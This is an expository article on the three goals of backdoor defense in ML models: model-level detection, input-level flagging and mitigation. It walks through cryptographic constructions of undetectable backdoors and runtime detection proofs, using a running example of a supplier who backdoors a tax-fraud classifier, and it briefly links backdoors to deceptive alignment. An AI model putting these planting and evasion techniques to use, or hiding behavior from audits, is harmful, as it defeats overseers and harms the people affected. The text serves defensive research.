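# Finding a backdoored model, flagging triggered inputs, or correcting outputs: three goals of backdoor defense

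## What a backdoor is and the three things a defender can try to do

A backdoor is a hidden property of a machine-learning model that makes the model misbehave on certain inputs and behave normally on almost all others. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that activates the backdoor. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defense, lists several ways to plant one. An attacker can poison the training data, inject malicious code, or directly alter the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. For example, an attacker can poison an image classifier's training data by stamping a small pattern on a few images and relabeling them as a class of the attacker's choice. After normal training, the classifier sorts ordinary pictures correctly but puts any picture with the pattern into the attacker's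 class.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) imagines that the US Internal Revenue Service wants a model to do the initial screening of tax filings. The model uses a filing and the agency's dossier on the filer to predict whether the filing is fraudulent. A human auditor scrutinizes the filings marked as fraud, and the agency approves the rest without further review. The agency cannot build such a model itself, so it hires a company called Eve, which delivers a model that classifies 90% of randomly drawn filings correctly.

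Eve has also put in a backdoor. In one version, the model passes every filing from people on a secret whitelist, and people on a secret blacklist face an audit with high probability. In the other version, any filing can be altered slightly so that the model passes it, for example by writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Only Eve has the secret key needed to find the right alteration, and the company sells these alterations to tax evaders.

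The trigger is the filer's identity in the first version and a particular spelling of the address in the second. The clean model is the one the agency would have had if Eve had done the job honestly. A clean model with 90% accuracy would still get one filing in ten wrong and let some fraudulent filings through, so one such filing doesn't prove that Eve planted a backdoor.

Ordinary testing does not help much either. The agency can easily estimate the model's accuracy on a random sample of filings, but Eve's model passes that test because almost no random filings carry a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, had earlier described a similar case, in which a bank outsources its loan classifier and the supplier sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that changes the least significant bits of the requested amount.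 They distinguish such backdoors from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool even honestly trained models. Anyone can potentially exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example, but using their backdoors requires a key that only the malicious trainer and the trainer's friends have.

### Three goals

Before using Eve's model, the agency could try to find out whether it contains a backdoor. This is called model-level detection. The defender has the model but no triggered input, and must decide whether the model as a whole is backdoored. Odd behavior alone is not enough evidence, since honestly trained models behave oddly too. The relevant comparison, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues build into their definition, is between models produced by a tampered training procedure and models produced by the honest one. A detector succeeds if it tells these two groups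 apart better than guessing would. A useful detector also has a low false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags.

The agency could instead wait until filings arrive and check whether each one activates a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this input-level detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender receives either the clean model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must determine which pair it received. False alarms are a serious problem because triggered inputs are rare. If one filing in 100,000 carries a trigger and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest filings, auditors will open about a thousand honest filings for every rigged one.

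In mitigation, the defender wants outputs as good as a clean model's, without needing to know whether the supplied model has a backdoor or which inputs would trigger it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to the computer scientist Or Zamir. A local mitigator takes one input and returns a corrected label for it. A global mitigator returns a whole new model.

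Their standard of success has two parts. The output must be accurate on average, and it must be "canonical", meaning essentially the same as the output of a model drawn from a distribution of clean models that the defender has defined without reference to the supplied model. The second part provides the security, because if Eve's choices make no real difference to the final answer, it does not matter whether she planted anything. Mitigation is only worth having if it takes significantly fewer resources than training a new model, which a defender with enough correctly labeled examples can always do.

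| Goal | What the defender receives | What the defender must output | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level detection | The model, with no triggered input | A verdict on the model | Telling backdoored models from honestly trained ones, with few false alarms |
| Input-level detection | The model and one input at runtime | A flag or a pass for that input | Flagging triggers and passing ordinary inputs |
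| Mitigation | The model, plus one input if the mitigation is local | A label (local) or a new model (global) | Outputs as good as a clean model's, whatever the supplier planted |

These goals would leave the agency in different positions. If it concludes that the model is backdoored, it has grounds to refuse it and perhaps sue Eve, but then it has no model. If a filing is flagged, it goes to an auditor, who still has to decide whether it is fraudulent. With a good mitigator, the agency gets usable answers on every filing but may never learn that Eve cheated or who paid for the service.

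### What the defender can see

How hard each goal is depends on the defender's access to the model. Under black-box access the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs, as the agency would if Eve kept the model on its own servers. Under white-box access the defender has the model's full description, including its weights. Much of the literature uses these terms for what the attacker can see or control, but in the paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues they describe the power of the user looking for backdoors, as they do here.

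Definitions of white-box access also differ. Abad and colleagues include the training data and the training procedure, and call a defender who has the weights but not the training data "gray-box". They also call it a standard assumption that the defender has a trusted set of benign samples. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game sees only examples labeled by the model under suspicion.

A defense that needs only black-box access is a stronger result than one that needs the weights, because a defender who can see the weights can use it too. For impossibility results, the stronger proof is one that detection fails even for a white-box defender, since it also covers black-box defenders. Christiano and colleagues study white-box defenders, while all the mitigators that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues construct need only black-box access.

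### Other names for the same goals

Terminology varies between papers. The Alignment Research Center's essay *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which accompanies Christiano and colleagues' paper, calls model-level detection "static" and input-level detection "dynamic". Abad and colleagues instead call a trigger static if it is the same on every input and dynamic if it varies. They use "offline" and "online" for the timing of a defense. An offline defense doesn't have to test the model, since checking a dataset before training also counts.

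*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a software platform for comparing attacks and defenses on image classifiers, comes closest to the division used here. It calls model-level detection "model inspection", input-level detection "input filtering", local mitigation "input reformation" and global mitigation "model sanitization". One example of model sanitization is fine-pruning, which targets neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. *HaS-Nets* (2020) calls both kinds of mitigation "blind defenses" because they aim to recover a model or an input without investigating the model for poisoned behavior.

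Other schemes use categories that span more than one of these goals. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), "sample inspection" covers both refusing to answer a suspicious input and deleting the suspected trigger before answering, which combines input-level detection with mitigation. The survey's "model inspection" covers both "diagnosis", which is model-level detection, and "purification", which adjusts the model to make it less sensitive to the trigger. "Backdoor removal" is the trickiest term, because Abad and colleagues define it as something a defender does after detecting a backdoor, while the subtitle of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' paper refers to removal without detection.

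### One backdoor, three verdicts

A toy example adapted from Christiano and colleagues' paper shows how much the goals can differ, and it is small enough to work out by hand.

Take a model that reads 20 bits and answers 0 or 1. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the model answers 0 on all of them except one. An honest developer's model has its exception at a point *a*, drawn uniformly at random, and the defender does not know *a*. An attacker draws a trigger *t*, also uniformly at random, and moves the exception there:

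- clean model: f(x) = 1 if x = a, and 0 otherwise
- backdoored model: f\*(x) = 1 if x = t, and 0 otherwise

(If *t* equals *a*, there is nothing to move, but the chance of this is about one in a million, so we can ignore it.) The backdoored and clean models disagree at exactly two inputs, *a* and *t*. The disagreement rate ε, the share of ordinary inputs on which they differ, is therefore 2/2²⁰, or about two in a million.

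Suppose the defender receives one of these models, clean or backdoored with equal probability, and must say which kind it is. Both kinds are functions with a single 1 at a uniformly random input, so any test returns "backdoored" with the same probability p on each. The chance of a correct verdict is then ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½, the same as guessing. More computing power doesn't help, because the defender could query all 1,048,576 inputs and find the 1 without learning whether the model is backdoored. A defender who knew *a* could settle the question with a single query there, but that amounts to knowing what the clean model looks like.

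A defender who receives an input along with the model can flag the input whenever the model answers 1. The backdoored model always answers 1 on its trigger, so this rule never misses. A clean model given a random input answers 1 only if that input is *a*, so the false alarm rate is one in 1,048,576. The model itself is no easier to judge than before, but the defender can now use the relation between model and input. The trigger is always the backdoored model's exception, whereas a random input is drawn independently of the clean model's exception and almost never matches it.

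Mitigation is easier still, because the defender can ignore the model and always answer 0, which is what the clean model would have output at the trigger. Whatever the attacker did, this answer differs from the clean model's at only one input, *a*. That one input may matter. If the exception at *a* stood for a single taxpayer with a lawful exemption, that person would lose the exemption, and the error would barely change an average over a million inputs. The toy example also makes mitigation easier than it would be in practice, because the defender knows in advance that 0 is nearly always right, and someone screening tax filings would not know that.

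How easy flagging is depends on whether the clean function is chosen before or after the trigger. In Christiano and colleagues' original version, the attacker chooses both functions after seeing the trigger. The attacker can then pick a clean function whose exception is at the trigger, and make the backdoored one by moving the exception to a random input. The backdoored model then answers 0 on its trigger, as an honest model does on nearly every input, so no flagging rule does better than chance. Always answering 0 would also be wrong at the trigger, though right on all but one input in a million. Christiano and colleagues prevent this by fixing the clean function before anyone draws the trigger.

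The three goals remain distinct for models more realistic than a lookup table with a single 1 in it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, for some training methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with white-box access. The Alignment Research Center responded that a defender can examine each input as it arrives instead of judging the model in isolation. The center is interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training because it infers that it is being trained, and badly when it infers that it is not. Whether examining inputs works, and whether mitigation can succeed where both kinds of detection fail, depends on why the same backdoor can be impossible to find by one method and easy to handle by another.

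## Proofs that a backdoored model can look exactly like a clean one

The toy model in the previous section answered 0 almost everywhere, so hiding one exception in it was easy. A useful classifier has much more structure, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that tampering need not leave a trace there either. In their definition, the attacker's training procedure returns a secret key along with the model, and anyone with the key can change an input slightly to make the model give the opposite answer.

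Such a backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test returns "backdoored" about equally often on models from this procedure and on models from the honest one. Write h for the honest model, h̃ for the backdoored one, and A for a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The requirement is that

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible.

"Efficient" means the test's running time grows polynomially with a security parameter n, roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means the gap shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. The definition concerns model-level detection. The paper's two main theorems differ in whether the test may look at the weights.

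### Hiding a backdoor from queries

The black-box theorem relies on digital signatures. A signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check whether a signature on a message is genuine. Producing a genuine signature on a new message requires the secret key, even for someone who has seen many signed messages.

Suppose Eve trains a good fraud classifier h for the tax agency. She treats each filing as three pieces: its main content w, a single bit y, and n further bits σ in places where small changes go unnoticed, such as the last digits of dollar amounts. She then delivers a model that works as follows:

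- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), output the label that y stands for
- otherwise, output h(w, y, σ)

To get a paying customer's filing past the fraud check, Eve sets y to "not fraud", signs (w, y) with her secret key, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the filing.

The delivered model and h give the same answer on every filing without a valid signature. To distinguish them, a test must submit a filing with a valid signature, without having Eve's secret key. Anyone could use such a test to forge signatures by running it and checking each of its queries against the verification key. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can forge signatures, so no efficient test can distinguish the two models. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to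 invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The paper first presents a simpler construction without signatures, which shows what the signatures add. Eve divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret bit for each. The backdoor fires when the parity of the signs in every group matches that group's bit. A given input matches by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who knows the bits can make it match by flipping at most n signs. Queries will not reveal this backdoor either, but an engineer who reads the network can copy out the secret bits and use them to trigger it. With signatures, the network contains only the verification key. The engineer may notice the verification step, which the construction does not hide, but still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

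So a white-box defender may well succeed at model-level detection here. Retraining is less promising because the verification step always rejects ordinary inputs, and in most natural implementations its weights then have a gradient of zero. Further gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, therefore does not change them.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

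The white-box theorem gives a much stronger guarantee for a much narrower class of models. It covers a training procedure called random Fourier features, which builds a network with one hidden layer. For an input x with d coordinates, the network computes

h(x) = sign( w₁·cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(⟨gₘ, x⟩ + bₘ)) )

where ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product of two vectors. The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and the shifts bᵢ uniformly at random, and then never changes them. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

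The attacker runs this procedure on the client's own data and tampers only with the random draw of the gᵢ. She picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ from a distribution that looks Gaussian except along the direction of s, where ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the samples lie in thin parallel layers.

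To use the backdoor, she adds s to an input. This moves the angle inside each cosine by some number of full turns plus a half turn, and

cos(θ + 2πk + π) = −cos θ

for every whole number k. All m terms change sign, so the sum changes sign and the label flips. The argument needs the input not to lie extremely close to the decision boundary. The key can also be sparse. It needs to touch only d^(1/c) coordinates for any constant c the attacker likes, which with c = 3 would be 100 coordinates out of a million.

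Suppose an efficient test could detect this backdoor. Given a batch of vectors, someone could use them as the gᵢ, carry out the rest of the training, and run the test on the finished network to learn whether the vectors came from the Gaussian or from the pancakes. Telling these apart is a form of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had already shown that this problem is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in high-dimensional space. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot do this efficiently, and they rely on that belief when designing encryption to withstand quantum computers. Any efficient detector that examines the weights and does noticeably better than guessing would therefore provide an efficient way to solve this lattice problem.

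Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues repeat the construction for a network of rectified linear units, a more common kind of artificial neuron. This version uses a different hardness assumption, based on sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Both networks have a single hidden layer with random weights that training does not change. Most modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which might erase a pattern in the initial weights. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, the MIT researcher Aleksander Mądry said the "cascading behavior" of multilayer networks makes proofs about them much harder.

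### Certifying robustness and holding suppliers to account

The theorems also imply limits on certifying that a classifier is robust to adversarial examples. Suppose a training algorithm always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor for this algorithm, she can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can tell it from the robust ones. An efficient certifier would therefore approve her classifier nearly as often as the robust ones.

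If the certifier can only query the model, the signature construction works with any training algorithm. If the certifier can read the weights, the 2022 paper has a proof only for the one-hidden-layer procedures above, though these allow any method of training the output weights, including methods designed for robustness. These results don't rule out making a model robust by changing it, for example by averaging its outputs over nearby inputs.

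Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results" for current forms of accountability when a client outsources training. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to accept the risk of a backdoor. The tax agency's audit would come out the same whether or not Eve had cheated, so it could neither clear her nor give the agency evidence to take to court. The conclusion is well supported for a client who can only submit queries. For a client who can read the weights of a deep network, it went further than the 2022 proofs, although later work has closed part of that gap.

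### When unlimited computing power does not help either

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to a class of deep networks and dropped the limit on the tester's computing power. They use total variation distance, the largest gap that any test, efficient or not, can achieve between how often it returns "backdoored" on backdoored models and on honest ones. If the distance is δ and the two kinds of model are equally likely, the best possible test is right with probability ½ + δ/2, which is 51.5% at a distance of 0.03.

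The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix A that training leaves frozen. The matrix has n columns and far fewer rows, m, so it compresses the input.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs by too much.
- Inputs consist of whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

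Vafa (2026) adds in the lecture slides *Backdoors in ML* that there is no hard limit on depth. Frozen random compression is a recognized technique because it roughly preserves distances between data points, but developers don't usually train large networks this way. The conditions also exclude an ordinary image classifier with ten output categories, since its last layers would have to compress as well.

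The attacker picks a random vector z whose n entries are all +1 or −1. She then draws each row of A from the Gaussian distribution, subject to the condition that its inner product with z is almost exactly zero. Then Az ≈ 0, so A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x. The attacker can change every coordinate of any input and the output will barely change, even if it should, whereas the 2022 backdoors flip a label after a small change. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair of inputs a collision and note that an attacker could use collisions to produce false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems.

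Honest and backdoored models are close because an honest random matrix almost always has vectors like z too. When m is much smaller than n, there are so many candidates (2ⁿ of them) that some are bound to make Az tiny by luck. Choosing z first and then a matrix to fit it produces each matrix with a probability proportional to N(A), the number of such vectors that the matrix has:

(probability of A when planted) ∝ (probability of A when honest) × N(A)

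If N(A) were the same for every matrix A, the two distributions would be identical. The paper's main technical step is proving that N(A) varies little from one matrix to the next. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is therefore about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors.

That is small but not zero, and a simple test attains it. Each backdoored row has almost no component along z, so it varies in n − 1 directions where an honest row varies in n, and the squares of the matrix entries add up to slightly less. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sum of squares averages 1,000,000 for honest matrices and about 999,900 for backdoored ones, but it fluctuates by about 1,414 from one matrix to the next. An auditor who uses this sum is right about 51.4% of the time, and according to the theorem no other test does much better. If the same supplier had delivered 800 models, each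 with its own secret vector, an auditor who pooled the sums would be right about 84% of the time. The 2022 and 2026 guarantees are therefore not directly comparable, because the 2022 guarantee allows a far smaller gap but holds only against efficient tests, while the 2026 guarantee allows a gap that is noticeable in principle but holds against all tests.

### Who holds the secret

Honest sampling and backdoored sampling can produce the same first layer with almost the same probability. The layer has special vectors in both cases, but Eve knows one only if she planted it. An auditor with unlimited computing power could search all 2ⁿ candidates and find such vectors either way, without learning whether Eve already had one. Whether the model contains a backdoor therefore depends on what Eve knows, which cannot be determined from the weights, apart from the faint statistical trace above. Defining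 a backdoor as a hidden property of a model fits poorly here, because clean models have the same property and differ only in that nobody can use it.

Bogdanov and colleagues assume that learning with errors, or LWE, is hard in order to prove that no one without z can efficiently find a comparable collision. LWE is the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small random error, and researchers believe it is hard for the same reasons as the lattice problems above. The key holder's advantage over everyone else grows roughly like 2^(n/m). The proof that the backdoor is undetectable doesn't need the assumption, so if LWE turned out to be easy, the models would be just as hard to tell apart, but Eve's customers could find collisions without paying her.

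The 2022 white-box construction lacks this second guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that, in the version based on continuous learning with errors, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Eve's key is well hidden in that version, but it gives her little that others could not get without it.

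An honest trainer could also use a planted vector z to prove that it trained a model, by keeping z private and revealing it later. Once z is revealed, checking the claim takes only two queries, one on the all-zeros input and one on z, to see whether the outputs nearly coincide.

Bogdanov and colleagues stress that their experiments are a proof of concept. They trained a network on small images of clothing. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a simple classifier on top of that layer reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. At that ratio of m to n, the theorem gives little protection. By the same arithmetic as before, the sum-of-squares test would be right about 58% of the time against a strong backdoor. In separate tests on single matrices with 100 columns, the planted vector gave products Az of length around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best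 of three search algorithms found none shorter than 0.03. Backdoors this strong fall outside the theorem, because honest matrices of that size almost never have such an extreme vector, so an unlimited search could reveal the planting. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but leave this open.

Other work targets more common networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim a provably undetectable backdoor for image classifiers that someone else has trained, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They add a small perturbation along a random direction to a few columns of each fully connected layer. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the guarantee holds only against efficient tests and assumes that sparse principal component analysis is computationally hard. Other constructions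 use obfuscated circuits to backdoor language models, but they require even the honest models to contain obfuscated code.

### Two things the proofs leave out

These theorems all show that a malicious trainer who follows a particular recipe can hide a backdoor. A less careful attacker may still leave traces that a detector can find. The theorems give no estimate of how often training without an attacker would produce a model that misbehaves on rare inputs. Collisions in honest networks of the 2026 kind come from compressing the input, and they are harmless as long as nobody can find them. A model that had learned by itself to behave badly in some situation would be different, because it would need some way of recognizing the situation and nobody would have drawn its weights from a specially designed distribution.

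The theorems also assume that the tester has no triggered input. A model that is undetectable under that assumption can still have triggers that are easy to spot. In the random Fourier features construction, the triggered input is x + s, so a defender who has the same filing from before and after Eve's alteration can subtract one from the other to get the key s. The same subtraction gives z in the 2026 construction. With the signature backdoor, a defender who has the weights can run the verification step on any incoming filing and see whether it accepts.

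### Checking the training instead of the model

If the agency can't tell from the weights whether Eve cheated, it could ask her to prove that she trained the model honestly. Cryptographic methods known as verifiable computation let one party convince another that it carried out an agreed computation correctly, and checking takes far less work than repeating the computation. The undetectability theorems do not apply here because the agency would have evidence of how Eve produced the model, as well as the model itself.

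A proof that Eve ran the right algorithm on the right data is not enough, because both the random Fourier features attack and the 2026 attack follow the prescribed algorithm exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three remedies. The client can supply the randomness, the trainer can prove that she sampled it correctly, or several servers can generate it jointly by a coin-flipping protocol that is safe unless all of them are dishonest. The joint protocol also avoids relying on a single supplier, who could plant a backdoor in the randomness.

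In *Backdoors in ML*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Alam and Saalmann (2026) describe two ways to ensure that a supplier trains a model honestly. In one, an honest party provides the randomness for training, and the supplier attaches a short cryptographic proof that it trained the model honestly. In the other, a client with private data trains the model jointly with the supplier through secure two-party computation, so that the supplier cannot depart from the agreed procedure or learn the data. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and Alam and Saalmann say that researchers still have to make both methods efficient enough for models of today's size.

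Verified training also assumes that the client knows which training procedure to require. It suits an agency that has the data and the method and lacks only the computers. If Eve provides the expertise as well, the agency has no agreed algorithm to check her work against, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave that case to future work. Even with an agreed algorithm, a proof that Eve followed it doesn't show that the training data was honest. If she supplies the training set and has relabeled the filings of a few favored clients, she can still give a valid proof that she trained the model correctly on that data.

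## Proofs about flagging a triggered input at runtime

An agency that can't check Eve's model or her training can still check each filing as it arrives. Christiano and colleagues devised a game between an attacker and a defender for input-level detection, and worked out when the defender can win.

Both players know a class F of possible models that answer 0 or 1, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. The game has four moves:

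1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and a clean model f from F.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored model f\* from F. It must disagree with f on x\*, and on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input from D, or f\* with x\*, each with probability ½, and must accept the clean pair or reject the backdoored one.

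The defender sees the full description of the model, knows ε, and can collect as many random inputs from D as needed, labeled by that model. Random guessing wins half the time. A class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if a single detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including those who know the method in advance and have unlimited computing power.

The order of moves 1 to 3 gives the defender a chance. An attacker who picked the trigger herself, or chose f after seeing it, could put the oddity in the clean model, as in the 20-bit example. When f is chosen first and the trigger x\* is drawn at random, x\* is a typical input for f. It need not be typical for f\*, which the attacker has to build around x\*.

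Eve can follow this rule if she can whitelist any taxpayer who happens to pay her. The theorems below do not cover her if she looks for the filings that are easiest to tamper with unnoticed. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a joint analysis of watermarks, attacks and defenses, lets the attacker choose specific inputs, which makes the defender's task harder in that respect.

### Relearning the model and taking a vote

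Suppose for now that the defender has unlimited computing power. The outcome then depends on ε and on the VC dimension of F, which measures how rich the class is. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them with 0s and 1s, it contains a function that outputs those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. In the 20-bit example, the class of models that output 1 on a single input has VC dimension 1, because no model in it outputs 1 on two inputs. The Alignment Research Center puts the VC dimension of neural networks close to their number of parameters.

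Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(d·ε) ),

where d is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. As classes grow richer, detection succeeds with confidence tending to 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The defense behind this result is easiest to understand by asking what the defender would like to know. The clean model's answer on the input in hand would settle everything, since a backdoored model must differ from the clean one on its trigger and a clean model cannot differ from itself. So the defender tries to predict that answer from the way the suspect model behaves elsewhere:

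- Draw a limited number of random inputs and label them with the suspect model.
- Predict the label of the input in hand from these examples alone, ignoring what the suspect model answers on it.
- Repeat with fresh examples many times, and flag the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the suspect model's answer.

Christiano and colleagues adapted this from work by Hanneke and colleagues on data poisoning. The Alignment Research Center calls it "distillation plus ensembling".

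A prediction can be wrong because the examples include an input on which the backdoored and clean models disagree, which gives the defender a tampered label, or because the labels are all correct but too few to learn from. Taking more examples increases the first risk and reduces the second. With m − 1 examples, a learning method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth makes a wrong prediction with probability at most d/m, and the chance of a tampered label is at most (m − 1)·ε. The proof sets m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of a tampered label at one in five or less.

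Repetition then protects against tampered labels. Each round draws its examples independently, so the chance that a quarter or more of r rounds include a tampered label is at most e^(−r/200), which is below one in 20,000 for 2,000 rounds. Repetition reduces ordinary prediction errors much less, because an input that is hard to predict from one batch of examples may be hard to predict from all of them. Those errors cause false alarms on at most 2d/m of clean pairs and misses on at most 4d/m of backdoored ones. Since the two cases are equally likely, the defender loses at most about 3d/m of the time.

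For a class with VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, each vote uses about 200,000 examples. The false alarm rate is at most 1% and the miss rate at most 2%, so the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, each vote can use only about 2,000 examples and the bound gives no guarantee, since 1 − 15dε is negative.

| Disagreement rate ε | Examples per vote | Confidence the proof guarantees | Confidence no method can exceed |
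|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 200,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 50% (guessing) | about 50% |

The last column comes from an attack that works for every class. The attacker takes a set of d inputs that the class shatters and gets f by labeling all but one of them with coin flips. If the trigger is one of the coin-flip inputs, she flips its label to get f\*. The labels are still random coin flips, so f\* on its trigger looks exactly like f on a random input. To stay within ε, she has to make each of these inputs rare, so D mostly produces the one remaining input, whose label never changes. In the million-to-one case, only about one trigger in a thousand is an input whose label she can flip, and the defender loses half of those.

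For a network with a billion parameters and a VC dimension of about the same size, the guarantee would reach 98.5% confidence only if the backdoor changed at most one answer in a trillion and each vote used about 200 billion examples. The Alignment Research Center notes that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. Networks usually learn from fewer examples than the theory requires, which also helps the defense. The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so a defender would have to use ordinary training instead.

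Christiano and colleagues also analyze a defense that skips the relearning. The defender picks a random model h with probability proportional to e^(−m·distance), where the distance is the share of inputs on which h and the suspect model f′ disagree. The defender flags the input if h and f′ give different answers on it. Because f and f\* are so close, no h is more than e^(2mε) times as likely to be picked when the suspect model is one of them as when it is the other. With m = 200,000 and ε of one in a million, this factor is about 1.5, so building f\* around the trigger can make a wrong prediction at most about 1.5 times as likely. The general guarantee is weaker than the one for voting by a logarithmic factor, but the defender can measure how often models picked this way disagree with the suspect model, and can sometimes get a stronger guarantee for that model.

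### Defenders with limited computing power

A real defender needs a method that runs in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if such a method reaches any desired confidence whenever ε is below one over some polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. Without this bound on ε, even a defender with unlimited computation would fail, by the theorem above.

Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. "Learnable" here means probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable. This requires a polynomial-time algorithm that can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random labeled examples drawn from any distribution. The defender uses this algorithm in place of the exponential-time one and takes a vote as before. The proof needs 922 votes for 99% confidence.

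The converse fails, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult a shared random function. The counterexample is a large collection of random functions, each with a single input where the developer has overwritten the answer. Nobody can learn a random function from a reasonable number of examples, but the defender can quickly check whether the current input matches the overwritten one, which is listed in the model's description. A clean model may have an overwritten input too, but a random input will almost never match it, so false alarms are rare. Christiano and colleagues consider this example somewhat contrived and conjecture that a version without the shared random function exists.

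### A trigger that no efficient defender can flag

For richer classes, the attacker can win against every efficient defender. The theorem covers polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, and relies on two cryptographic tools.

One is a puncturable pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key K and an input and returns a bit. Without K, the bits look like coin flips. The holder of K can "puncture" the key at one chosen input. The punctured key still gives the right bit for every other input, but at the chosen input the right bit looks like a coin flip even to someone who has the punctured key.

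The other is an indistinguishability obfuscator, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same size behave identically on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their scrambled versions. Jain, Lin and Sahai have built such obfuscators from well-studied hardness assumptions.

The attacker picks a key K at random, and the clean model f is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function with key K. Once she knows the trigger x\*, she punctures K at x\* and writes a second program that returns a hard-coded wrong bit on x\* and uses the punctured key on every other input. The backdoored model f\* is the obfuscated version of this second program. It differs from f only on x\*, one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

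To prove that no efficient defender can tell (f, x) from (f\*, x\*), Christiano and colleagues use a hybrid argument. They go from one pair to the other in small steps and show that each step is invisible:

1. Replace the random input x with x\*. This changes nothing, because x\* was also a random draw from D and f did not depend on it.
2. Replace f with an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key and has the right bit for x\* written into it. This program gives the same answers as f everywhere, so the obfuscator hides the difference.
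3. Flip the written-in bit, which turns the program into f\*. To someone with only the punctured key, the right bit looks like a coin flip, and so does its opposite. A defender who noticed the change could predict the pseudorandom function at x\*.

An efficient defender who did noticeably better than guessing would have to detect at least one of these steps, and so would break either the obfuscator or the pseudorandom function.

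A defender with unlimited computing power still wins. Suppose the inputs are 100 bits long and each model's description fits in a million bits. The class of models then has VC dimension at most a million, so a hundred million examples would be enough to predict the clean label with 99% accuracy. The chance that any of them is the one changed input is around one in 10²². The examples contain the needed information, but no efficient algorithm can extract it. Anyone who had K could flag the trigger immediately by computing the clean answer and comparing it with the model's output.

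The proof assumes an attacker who writes the model's function herself. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot get this kind of protection. Kaneko studies whether a defender can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, then training learned it from those examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples could run the same training and learn it too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

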